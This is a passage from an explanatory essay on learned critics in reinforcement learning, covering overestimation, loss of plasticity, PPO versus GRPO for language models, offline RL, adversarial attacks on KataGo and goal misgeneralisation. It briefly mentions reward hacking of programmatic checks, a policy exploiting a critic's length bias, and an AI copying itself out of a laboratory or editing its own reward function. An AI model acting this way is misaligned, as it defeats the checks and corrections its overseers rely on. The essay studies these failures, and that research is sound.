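| Half-cheetah | 8,401 | 6,470 | 9,793 | 9,533 |

The twin critics raised the ant's score by a very large amount and the walker's by a large amount. They raised the hopper's score mainly in combination with the other changes. For the half-cheetah, adding them to the basic method cut the score by 23%, and the full method did slightly better without them.

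One way pessimism can do harm is by keeping the agent from discovering its mistake. Suppose a side door in the dog's corridor leads to food worth 1, but the critic values going through it at 0.2. The dog will keep taking the familiar route worth 0.81, and no reward will ever correct the 0.2. If the critic had overrated the door instead, the dog would have tried it and found out. Optimism therefore encourages exploration, at the risk of some disappointment. (Errors about actions that the agent cannot try at all are a more serious problem.)

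*Mitigating Estimation Errors by Twin TD-Regularized Actor and Critic* (2023) reports that twin critics usually underestimate value early in learning, or when the reward signal or the agent's information about its situation is faulty. Underestimating early may be especially harmful, because the agent most needs to explore then. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that overestimation can help or hurt depending on the task. Designers can now greatly reduce the bias, but they have no single setting that suits every task.

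### Early experience and the primacy bias

A critic's network may lose the ability to learn from its targets, even if they are accurate. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents can learn so much from their first experiences that they fail to learn properly from later ones. They named the effect after a similar bias in people.

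In the first experiment, a simulated four-legged robot learned to run using soft actor-critic, a common method that trains two critics. One version collected 100 steps of experience and updated its networks 100,000 times on that sample before continuing normally. It had still not recovered after almost a million further steps.

No designer would choose such extreme early training, but a milder version had a similar effect. With nine updates per step instead of the usual one, the robot again performed poorly. The researchers then gave all the experience it had collected to a new agent with fresh networks, which learned quickly. The old networks had therefore been unable to make use of data that were good enough to learn from.

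The remedy was to periodically reset part or all of each network to random weights while keeping the replay buffer. Performance dropped after each reset but usually recovered quickly. The table gives average scores for the middle half of the results, with each method at its best settings.

| Learning method and test | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | 0.38 | 0.48 |
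| Soft actor-critic, simulated robots | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, simulated robots controlled from images | 569 | 762 |

Of the three methods, only soft actor-critic has overlapping uncertainty ranges. Resets helped most when the agent reused its experience heavily. With 32 updates per step, they more than doubled soft actor-critic's score. They did not help much in tasks the agent already learned reliably. Emptying the replay buffer in addition to resetting was very harmful.

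Resets also fixed critics that had failed in other ways. In one task, an agent had to swing up a pole and received a reward only when it succeeded. About 2% of its stored attempts had reached the goal, yet it made no progress. Nikishin and colleagues think the critic was learning mostly from its own outputs and had settled on a useless solution, much as Samuel's checkers program could have settled on giving every position the same score. In another task, the critic's estimates had diverged and did not recover after hundreds of thousands of steps. With resets, agents learned both tasks almost perfectly.

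### Networks that gradually stop learning

*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) suggests that the primacy bias may be one case of a broader fault called loss of plasticity. Plasticity is the ability to keep learning. Losing it differs from forgetting, in which a network gets worse at old tasks after learning new ones.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, first tested this without reinforcement learning, so that the agent's own behaviour could not affect the data. They trained an image-recognition network on thousands of tasks in a row. In each task, the network learned to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, from 1,200 images and was then tested on 200 new ones. The network got up to 88% right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th it did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse,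 even though the tasks had not become harder. An earlier version of the paper (2023) reports a fall from 89% to 77%.

In a second test, a larger network learned to recognise five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same images, so its earlier learning was helping. After 40 kinds it began to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower.

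They then trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk with PPO, a widely used actor-critic method that developers have also used to train language models. The friction of the floor changed every two million steps, so the ant had to keep adjusting its walk. It learned well before the first change and did worse and worse afterwards. The ant also failed when the friction stayed the same, a setting in which an agent's data still change as its behaviour does. Its performance improved for about three million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million it was failing on every attempt.

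Most of the units in the ant's networks had become dormant. A typical unit outputs 0 if its total input is negative. If its weights drift until the input is negative in every situation, the unit always outputs 0 and small changes to the weights make no difference, so ordinary training cannot reactivate it. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Prakash, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a warning sign that covers more than dormant units. Before a network fails on a new task, its error becomes almost flat in most directions, so the usual method of adjusting weights downhill has little slope to follow.

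### What a stale critic does to an agent

The ant results concern the whole agent, so they do not show how much of the damage was in the critic. But the corridor example shows why a critic that cannot learn would matter. Suppose the dog's critic is stuck at its old values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and the dog's owner stops filling the bowl. The reward function correctly gives 0 at the empty bowl, which produces an error of −1 every time, but the critic's values do not change.

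The actor can still learn, but only from the stale critic's errors. Walking from A to B gives an error of 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, and walking from B to C also gives 0, so neither error discourages the dog from setting out. At C, walking on to the empty bowl gives −1, turning back gives −0.19, and standing still gives −0.1. The actor will come to favour standing still at C because that error is the least negative.

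Many AI systems avoid this problem because their developers stop training them before release. The agents that LeCun and Byrnes describe would learn throughout their lives, as animals do, so their critics would have to keep learning for years. A correct fixed reward would not be enough to keep those critics accurate.

Dohare and colleagues found a fairly simple remedy, which they call continual backpropagation. It resets a very small number of the least useful units at a time, instead of whole layers. In one image network, it replaced about one unit in the last layer every 200 updates. A new unit initially has no effect on the rest of the network, so the reset does little harm to what the network has already learned.

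This removed the loss of plasticity entirely in the test with 100 kinds of object. Combining it with a small penalty on large weights kept the ant on unchanging ground improving for the full 50 million steps. The penalty alone reduced the damage, but it kept the weights too small for the ant to settle fully on a good way of walking.

In tests on recognising scrambled handwritten digits, larger networks lost less plasticity than small ones, but even the largest lost some. Normalisation, another common way to steady a network, rescales its internal signals to a standard range, and it made the loss worse. These tests used classifiers, and a critic might respond differently. Linear networks avoid the loss altogether, according to *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024), but they can represent only simple values.

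## Can an agent do without a learned critic?

Learned critics can be unstable, and a designer can avoid this problem by leaving the critic out. The agent acts until the task ends, and the actor then makes each action the agent took more or less likely, in proportion to the return that followed. The best-known version is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992.

*Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* (Fox and Loewenstein, 2025) argues that an agent without a learned critic still needs some measure of value. The agent uses the return as a rough estimate of an action's value, then discards it. Immediate reward cannot replace the return because it leaves out later consequences. A dog that learned only from immediate reward would learn to steal a sausage, whatever happened afterwards. The agent also has to remember the whole episode before it can learn from any of it. Fox and Loewenstein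 direct this argument at researchers who prefer critic-free models of animal learning because those models look simpler.

### Subtracting a baseline

Suppose the dog chooses between a left bowl with 10 biscuits and a right bowl with 8. A single number θ (theta) sets its policy, and a higher θ makes left more likely. While the dog still picks each bowl half the time, the standard rule (ignoring the learning rate) adds half the return to θ after the dog goes left and subtracts half the return after it goes right. A baseline is a number that the agent subtracts from the return before updating θ.

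| Choice | Return | Change in θ, no baseline | Change in θ, baseline of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | +5 | +0.5 |
| Right | 8 | −4 | +0.5 |
| Average | 9 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

Without a baseline, each visit to the right bowl makes the dog more likely to go right again, because 8 biscuits is still a positive return. The updates favour the left only when averaged over many visits. With a baseline of 9, every visit moves θ in the correct direction. Subtracting any number b leaves the average change in θ the same, because it lowers the left update by b/2 and raises the right one by b/2, and the dog chooses each bowl equally often. The changes also cancel for other policies, as long as b doesn't depend on the action. A good baseline is close to the average return, which is the value of the situation, so a critic can supply it.

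### Why longer tasks are noisier

Now suppose the dog turns left or right at random at each of many junctions, and only the first turn decides whether it gets a food reward of 1 at the end. If the dog learns from the outcome alone, all its turns get the same credit.

The noise scale measures how much harm this does. It is the variance of the update from one attempt, divided by the squared size of the average update. This is roughly how many attempts the agent must average to bring the noise down to the size of the signal. The table shows the noise scale when each junction has its own θ.

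| What the dog learns from | 10 junctions | 100 junctions |
|---|---|---|
| Final reward | 19 | 199 |
| Final reward minus the average of 0.5 | 9 | 99 |
| TD errors of a perfect critic | 0 | 0 |

The baseline halves the noise, but the noise still grows. A perfect critic removes the noise because its value changes from 0.5 to either 1 or 0 at the first junction, so every later TD error is zero.

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that if the only reward is a final score between 0 and 1, the noise scale of outcome-only learning grows at most in proportion to the number of steps, as long as the signal does not shrink. In the paper's tests on a simulated running robot, the noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032 when episodes lengthened from 5 steps to 200.

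### From a critic to a group average

Language models are the main test of whether critics are worth having. A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In reinforcement learning, each token is an action, the text so far is the situation, and the reward usually comes only at the end. A long chain of reasoning can contain thousands of actions.

Early systems used PPO, with a critic that predicted the final reward from each point in the text. PPO scores a token by adding up the TD errors from that token onwards, with a weight that is multiplied by λ at each step, much as in TD(λ). This score, called the advantage, estimates how much better the token was than the policy's average choice. The critic is typically as large as the language model, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

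The Chinese company DeepSeek removed the critic in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group average. Suppose it gives four answers and only the first is right:

| Answer | Reward | Minus the average (0.25) | Divided by the standard deviation (0.43) |
|---|---|---|---|
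| First | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| Each of the others | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Every token in the first answer gets a score of 1.73, including those in any mistakes that didn't matter, while every token in the other three gets −0.58, even where the reasoning was sound. If all four answers are right, or all are wrong, every score is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

The group's average reward estimates the value of the question before the model has written anything. This average includes the reward of the answer being evaluated, which, with four answers, shrinks the expected update by a quarter but leaves its direction unchanged. Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect, because it gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the answers get the same reward. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits that step.

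The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO saves memory because the trainer keeps two copies of the model instead of three. But GRPO needs many attempts from the same starting point. DeepSeek sampled 64 answers to each question, which is easy for a language model, but an animal cannot return to exactly the same situation that many times.

### A program as the reward function

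In *DeepSeekMath*, the reward came from another learned model, which DeepSeek retrained in some experiments as the policy changed. For many maths problems, a short program can replace the reward model by extracting the final answer and comparing it with the known one. For coding problems, a program can run tests on the agent's code.

A check like this is a fixed reward function, because nothing the language model learns will change it. It also suits learning without a critic, because the return is a single number with two possible values, whereas in a video game rewards add up over an episode and returns vary widely. The check still scores only what it examines, so a faulty argument that arrives at the right number earns full reward, and a loophole in the check would encourage reward hacking.

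### How well did the old critics work?

DeepSeek then used GRPO to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. According to Wei and colleagues, open-source developers largely abandoned critics after its success.

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) had already found evidence that those critics contributed little. They took unfinished solutions to maths problems, had the model complete each one 256 times, and used the share of correct completions as a reference value. They then gave PPO's critic five possible next steps and checked whether it rated the best one highest. For most of training, its accuracy was only slightly above the 20% expected by chance. Its errors were also larger at later steps in a solution.

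This critic's predictions explained 70 to 90% of the variance in returns, so it was well trained by the usual measure. The two results are compatible if the critic mainly distinguished easy problems from hard ones. That would explain most of the variance without helping to choose between five steps in the same solution, especially as most steps barely changed the chance of success.

VinePPO estimates value by sampling instead of using a learned critic. At each step of a solution, the model writes nine continuations, and the average of their rewards is the value. If three of nine succeed before a step and six of nine after it, the step's advantage is 6/9 − 3/9, or about 0.33. VinePPO beat both PPO and GRPO on two sets of maths problems. Its updates took up to five times as long as PPO's, yet it reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time with a small model and two-thirds with a larger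 one. Estimating the value of individual steps was therefore worth the extra computation, even though the learned critic's estimates had been poor.

The computation required rises with the number of continuations at every step, as the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) notes. An agent that edits files or sends messages would also have to restore the outside world to its earlier state before each continuation.

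### Repairing the critic

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, traced the failure of PPO on long answers to two faults in how developers set up the critic. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought.)

Developers usually started the critic as a copy of a reward model trained to score only finished answers. The critic gave low scores to unfinished text, so its value estimates rose as an answer went on, producing positive TD errors unrelated to quality. These errors accumulated most on early tokens, so training made the model more likely to produce those tokens, and its answers shortened until it stopped reasoning at length.

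The other fault was the usual setting of λ = 0.95. At that setting, a reward 100 tokens away has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, so the values of early tokens depended almost entirely on the critic's own later predictions.

Yuan and colleagues' method, VC-PPO, first trains the critic on complete answers from a frozen policy. The main training then uses λ = 1 for the critic, which removes bootstrapping from its targets, and a lower λ for the actor. On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, VC-PPO scored 48.8% and GRPO scored 38.9%. GRPO was slightly ahead on a set of general science questions.

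A month later, some of the same researchers at ByteDance added further changes in *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). One change raises the actor's λ as the answer gets longer, to 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. All the methods below started from the same 32-billion-parameter model. Their scores are now out of date and are useful only for comparing the methods.

| Method | AIME 2024 score (%) |
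|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| GRPO, as DeepSeek reported | 47 |
| DAPO, a later method without a critic | 50 |
| VAPO | 60 |
| VAPO without training the critic first | 11 |
| VAPO without a separate λ for the critic | 33 |
| VAPO without extra imitation of correct answers | 54 |

A badly prepared critic was clearly worse than no critic. The evidence that a good critic helps is weaker than the ten-point lead over DAPO suggests, because about six of those points depend on the extra imitation of correct answers, which is unrelated to the critic and which DAPO lacked.

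### When does a critic pay for itself?

Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, while varying the batch size, meaning the number of attempts behind each update. A larger batch averages out noise, but it cannot correct a critic whose errors push the policy in the wrong direction. They describe this with a formula for how closely an update points in the best direction, where 1 is perfect:

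alignment ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

B is the batch size, ν (nu) is the noise scale, and c is the alignment that an unlimited batch would give. Suppose a critic cuts ν from 1,000 to 100 but lowers c from 1 to 0.8:

| Batch size | With the critic | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| 1,500 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

The experiments mostly followed this pattern. In a simple pendulum task, the batch size at which GRPO overtook a heavily bootstrapped version of PPO rose from 4 with 5-step episodes to 256 with 25-step episodes and 65,536 with 200-step episodes. PPO versions that bootstrapped less stayed competitive for longer.

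In the most relevant experiment, a small language model learned to complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, with up to 64 turns per task and hidden programmatic tests to score the result. PPO, which uses a learned critic, beat GRPO, which does not, by up to 5.9 points at batch sizes of 128 and 512 attempts per update. PPO at 128 matched GRPO at 512, using about 91 hours of GPU time instead of 342. At 2,048, the two methods tied, and GRPO used 18 to 29% less computation. These results come from one training run per setting, and the critics had access to the hidden tests, which probably made them more accurate than ordinary critics.

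On this evidence, a critic is worth using when attempts take a lot of time or computation, tasks are long and each update uses few attempts, provided developers pretrain it well and bootstrap from it only lightly. When attempts are quick to run and the agent can repeat the same task many times, a group average works as well with less computation.

Research in 2026 on long agent tasks has not settled on either approach. *VICT* (2026) keeps GRPO's groups and looks for other ways to credit individual actions. *FOCUS* (Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) combines a learned critic with VinePPO's sampling, but samples continuations only where they are expected to improve the critic most. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) uses a frozen, pretrained critic as the reward, so training doesn't have to wait for long answers to finish. This turns a learned value into a fixed reward that outcomes no longer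 correct. The policy exploited the critic's length bias until the researchers reduced the critic's score to pass or fail.

### Sutskever on emotions

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, argued for value functions in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said that a model trained only on outcomes learns nothing until it finishes a task, however long that takes. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. With a value function, a model that gives up on an approach after a thousand steps of thought could likewise learn immediately not to try it again. Patel suggested that the value of unfinished work might be too hard to learn, since a programmer can pursue a wrong idea and then abandon it. Sutskever thought deep learning could learn it.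 He added that anything a value function makes possible can also be done without one, only more slowly, which is consistent with GRPO catching up at large batch sizes.

Sutskever also suggested that human emotions act as a kind of value function. He recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man could still talk well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. In Sutskever's view, emotions are useful in so many situations because they are simple, though he thought hunger guides people badly now that food is plentiful.

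This blurs the line between innate reward and learned value. The chess player's alarm is a learned value, since nobody is born knowing what a bishop is worth. But Sutskever describes the influence of emotions as "hardcoded by evolution", which fits a fixed reward function better than a critic. Overeating shows the difference, because a person may predict quite accurately how good the next slice of cake will taste and still eat too much. The fault is in what the innate circuits reward, so more experience will not correct it.

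Sutskever's wording is compatible with both, because he said that emotions modulate the value function, as innate circuits do in Byrnes's model when they override the critic. The man with brain damage could have lost the innate reactions, the learned predictions or the link between them, and we can't tell which from the story. But the robustness Sutskever admires comes from simple, innate signals, so it is no reason to expect a large critic trained on maths problems to be robust too.

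## What happens when an agent relies on its critic in unfamiliar situations?

A reward function scores what happens, so it can correct a plan only after the agent has carried it out. Until then, the agent relies on its critic to estimate how well the plan will turn out. If the plan is unlike anything the agent has tried, that estimate has never been checked against actual rewards.

The critic's error did little harm in the corridor, because the dog could keep returning to the bowl until the food corrected it. Now suppose the dog finds a gap in the garden fence. Gaps and doors have always led somewhere interesting, so its critic values the gap at 3, but this one opens onto a main road. TD learning could lower the gap's value afterwards only if the dog survived. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes makes the same point about AI systems. Their inventive plans are usually unlike their training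 data, and correction would come too late for some of these plans, such as a system copying itself out of a laboratory or editing its own reward function.

### Why more search can make things worse

An agent that compares more plans is more likely to find a good one, but also more likely to find one that its critic badly overrates. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is worth −5, but the critic values it at 10. The critic rates the other plans correctly, and their true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The agent considers a random selection of plans and carries out the one the critic rates highest.

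| Plans considered | Chance of choosing a trap | Average true value of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.85 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −2.79 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | −5.00 |

The critic rates 99.9% of plans correctly, and its average error is 0.015. A short search helps, but a long one almost always ends in a trap.

Ordinary random error is less harmful, although it makes the highest estimate too high, as it does in Q-learning. Suppose the true values and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The plan with the highest estimate then has a true value that is, on average, half its estimate. The best of 10 plans has an average estimate of 2.18 and an average true value of 1.09, while the best of 1,000 has an average estimate of 4.58 and an average true value of 2.29. Considering more plans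 widens the gap between the estimate and the true value, but the chosen plan is still better on average. Search does harm when the largest errors are much bigger than the real differences between plans.

### Learning from a fixed set of data

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns only from recorded experience, usually because trial and error would be expensive or dangerous. The recorded rewards can be accurate, but the agent cannot test its estimates.

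Suppose a critic learns about the corridor from recordings of a dog that always walked straight to the food. The dog never jumped out of the window at B, but the critic is a neural network, so it still produces a value for jumping, which by chance is 3. In Q-learning, the target for walking from A to B uses the highest estimate at B, so it becomes 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 instead of 0.81. A dog that could act would try the jump, get nothing and lower the estimate. The recordings contain no jumps, so the estimate stays at 3 and raises the values of earlier situations.

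Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named this problem extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. It occurs when a critic gives an unrealistic value to a combination of situation and action that the data do not contain. Missing data are the main cause, but the recorded outcomes may also be unrepresentative if an action's outcome depends on chance. A critic that fits the data well overall may also fit poorly in the situations that the new policy would visit most.

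They tested a standard actor-critic method on a simulated hopping robot, using three sets of recorded experience.

| Source of the data | Result for the agent that learned from them |
|---|---|
| One agent's whole training run, with a lot of random variation in its actions | Did worse than the agent that collected the data, with unstable value estimates |
| Another agent that was learning at the same time, from the same data | Did much worse than the other agent in every trial |
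| A trained expert | Soon abandoned the expert's actions and failed to learn, as its value estimates diverged |

The second test is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and the same data, but only one chose the actions in those data. Only that agent tried actions it had overrated and observed the results.

The problem also occurs in video games. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested existing methods on recordings of Atari games and found that they played worse than the policy that made the recordings. The methods with the most stable value estimates did best.

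Fujimoto and colleagues addressed the problem by keeping the agent close to the data. One network generates actions that the recorded policy might have taken, another adjusts them slightly, and the critic picks the best. Like TD3, the method uses the lower of two critics' estimates, which penalises unfamiliar situations. They proved that a version that stores its values in a table does at least as well as the recorded policy, provided that the same action in the same situation always has the same outcome and the agent starts from a situation in the data.

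### The price of a cautious critic

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, changed the critic's estimates instead of restricting the actions. Their method, CQL, trains the critic to minimise

α (average Q over the policy's actions − average Q over the recorded actions) + ½ (TD error)²

Here α is the strength of the penalty, not the learning rate. The penalty lowers the estimates for actions that the agent's policy favours and raises them for actions in the data. If the policy chooses each action as often as it appears in the data, the two effects cancel.

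For a single choice that ends the task, the estimates settle at

Q(a) = true value − α (p(a)/d(a) − 1)

where p(a) is how often the agent's policy takes action a, and d(a) is how often the data do. Suppose that a left bowl and a right bowl are both worth 1, the recorded dog went left 90% of the time, and the agent's policy chooses each bowl half the time. With α at 0.1, the left bowl gets an estimate of 1.04 and the right bowl gets 0.6. The policy's average estimate is 0.82, safely below the true value of 1, although the estimate for the left bowl is slightly too high. Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that this average will not exceed the policy's true value if α is large enough. The more data there are, the smaller α can be.

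The same example shows the drawback of caution. If the right bowl is really worth 1.3, its estimate rises only to 0.9, and an agent choosing by these estimates would still go left. A low estimate from a cautious critic can mean either that an action is bad or that it is good but rare in the data.

In practice, the benefits of this caution often outweighed its drawbacks. Kumar and colleagues report that CQL often achieved two to five times the final return of earlier methods. On several datasets recorded from people, it was the only method tested that did better than imitating those people.

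In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Oh (2026) try to reduce the excess pessimism by training a cautious critic on several recorded steps at a time instead of one. The critic's targets then depend more on recorded rewards and less on its own estimates for untried actions. They report less pessimism and consistently better results than one-step methods on a standard set of tests. The estimates also stay closer to the value of the recorded policy, so part of the method's safety comes from staying near the recorded data.

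These methods deal with unfamiliar actions in recorded situations. CQL's training never uses the critic's value for a situation outside the data, but the agent may still encounter such a situation when it acts after training.

### A superhuman Go program with a blind spot

A critic can misjudge unfamiliar situations even after enormous experience with a correct reward. KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, learned by playing against itself and was rewarded for winning, which was exactly what its designers wanted. One output of its neural network suggests moves, and another, the critic, estimates the chance of winning. KataGo uses both to search possible continuations before each move, and its developers measure the amount of search in "visits".

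In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could look up the KataGo network's output for any position but could not see its weights. An early version won by getting KataGo to pass too soon, but a simple rule prevented this. Wang and colleagues then trained a stronger adversary with about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

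| KataGo's visits per move | Games played | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

By one estimate, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, it needs more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The adversary generally plays poorly, and human amateurs beat it.

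In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of the game, and often drops sharply only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from the game records and won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer.

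Searching further ahead reduced the adversary's success, but KataGo's search still relied on its network to evaluate the positions it reached. Through training, the adversary had learned to exploit the critic's largest errors. Many people had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before, so ordinary opponents seem to have missed it.

### How the defences fared

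In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning. After further training against the improved KataGo, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence further and tried two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can compare distant points directly. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

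| Defence | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, until December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, until December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring and gift positions, until May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the last round's attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
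| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position.

The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the ring attack on the December 2023 network won only 27% of games at 65,536 visits. The separately trained attacker in the table won only 4% at 4,096 visits. Finding attacks also took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. But learning to handle one kind of ring did not reliably help KataGo handle others, even though human players find them all about equally easy.

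KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, which then fails on large groups. The transformer's losses suggest that the convolutional architecture was not the main cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because an opponent with the same blind spot is unlikely to exploit it. In July and August 2026, KataGo moved to transformer networks, which are stronger and more efficient than its earlier ones. The earlier transformer was a different and weaker network, but its losses are a reason to doubt that the change alone will remove the weakness.

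### Learning the wrong goal

KataGo is still trying to win when it misjudges a ring, whereas in goal misgeneralisation an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong aim. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) count a failure as goal misgeneralisation if the agent gets little reward but seems, from its behaviour, more likely to be pursuing some goal than acting aimlessly.

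Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and must get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the monsters and ran to the right end, usually ignoring the coin. The reward function was correct throughout, but during training, going to the right end had earned exactly the same reward as getting the coin, so training did not favour the coin.

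Langosco and colleagues then examined the actor and critic separately. They gave the critic 950 images from different stages of the levels, some with a coin and some without. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. Next, they made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall, so an actor with the same aim would have stopped there or come back. Instead, all 114 times the actor reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

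The critic had therefore learned to value being at the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. The critic's errors had helped train the actor, but only in the training levels, where the agent never got past the wall. After training, the actor chose its moves without the critic, so the critic did not directly cause the behaviour in the new levels. An agent that planned with this critic would make a different mistake by going to the wall and staying there.

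In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests brought a reward. It trained where chests were plentiful and keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful instead, it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. This resembles the conflation of reward and value, except that the reward function was correct and the agent learned to treat the keys as a goal.

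Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the CoinRun training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents could find coins anywhere in a level after training with coins spread over its rightmost fifth. Varying the reward's position helped less in a maze where agents were trained to reach cheese near the top right corner. The agent kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area in training.

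### Which remedies suit which errors

A remedy that works for random errors may do nothing about an aim that every trained agent gets wrong in the same way.

| Kind of error | Example | Effect of more search |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | An estimate of 1.1 for a plan worth 1 | Usually better results, though worse than predicted |
| Rare, large error found by search | A value of 10 for a trap worth −5 | Better results at first, then much worse |
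| Consistent wrong aim | A high value for the end wall in CoinRun, with or without a coin | More effective pursuit of the wrong aim |

An ensemble is a group of critics trained separately for the same task. Averaging their estimates reduces random error, and disagreement between them can be a sign that a plan is unfamiliar. Suppose three critics value a familiar plan at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and an unfamiliar one at 0, 1.5 and 3. The unfamiliar plan has the higher average, 1.5 against 1.0. But if the agent subtracts the standard deviation as an uncertainty penalty, the unfamiliar plan's score falls to 0.28 and the familiar plan's only to 0.92, so the agent chooses the familiar plan. Like CQL, this method will reject some good plans.

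A penalty for disagreement has no effect when all the critics make the same mistake. Langosco and colleagues found that agents trained from different random starting points learned the same wrong goals, so their critics would probably all assign the wall a high value. The evidence from Go is more mixed. Wang and colleagues' adversary, used without adjustment against two other superhuman programs, won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games, so combining programs might make an attack harder. But human players have used ring attacks to beat several different programs, which suggests that the programs share a weakness.

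Wider training can correct a shared mistake if it includes situations where the right and wrong aims lead to different actions. But such situations may be too rare to matter in ordinary training. Suppose a mouse learns to find cheese in mazes, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99% of them. A mouse that always goes to that corner loses at most 1% of the possible return. If training stops once the return is within 2% of the best possible, it can end with the mouse still always going to the corner.

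Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied training in which a second program chooses the mazes and searches for those with the highest regret, which is the best possible return minus the agent's own. For the corner-seeking mouse, it would choose mazes with the cheese elsewhere, so the mouse would have to learn to look for cheese. The researchers prove that an agent within some margin of the best result under this training will also get a return within that margin of the best possible on any mixture of the available mazes.

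In the experiments, training on a fixed mixture of mazes produced goal misgeneralisation. Training on high-regret mazes was more reliable, and the more advanced methods failed less often, but some agents still learned the wrong goal. The proof also requires the reward to be correct in the rare mazes, where a designer may not have checked it.

The method also requires the second program to find the worst situations, or come close. The nine rounds of attack and defence in Go used a similar idea, and new attackers still found rings that beat KataGo. A method that works in small mazes may therefore miss important cases in a task with far more possible situations.

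If designers cannot create the revealing situations before release, the agent will have to handle them afterwards. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent pursued the coin correctly after further learning in levels where the coin was in new places, although it received no reward there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also cite work on agents that detect unfamiliar situations and ask an expert what to do. Asking could stop the dog at the fence before it reached the road, but only if the agent recognised that the situation was unfamiliar. A high estimate does not show that a situation is familiar, since KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% while its ring was in danger.

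## Will such an agent pursue the reward, or what its critic has learned to value?

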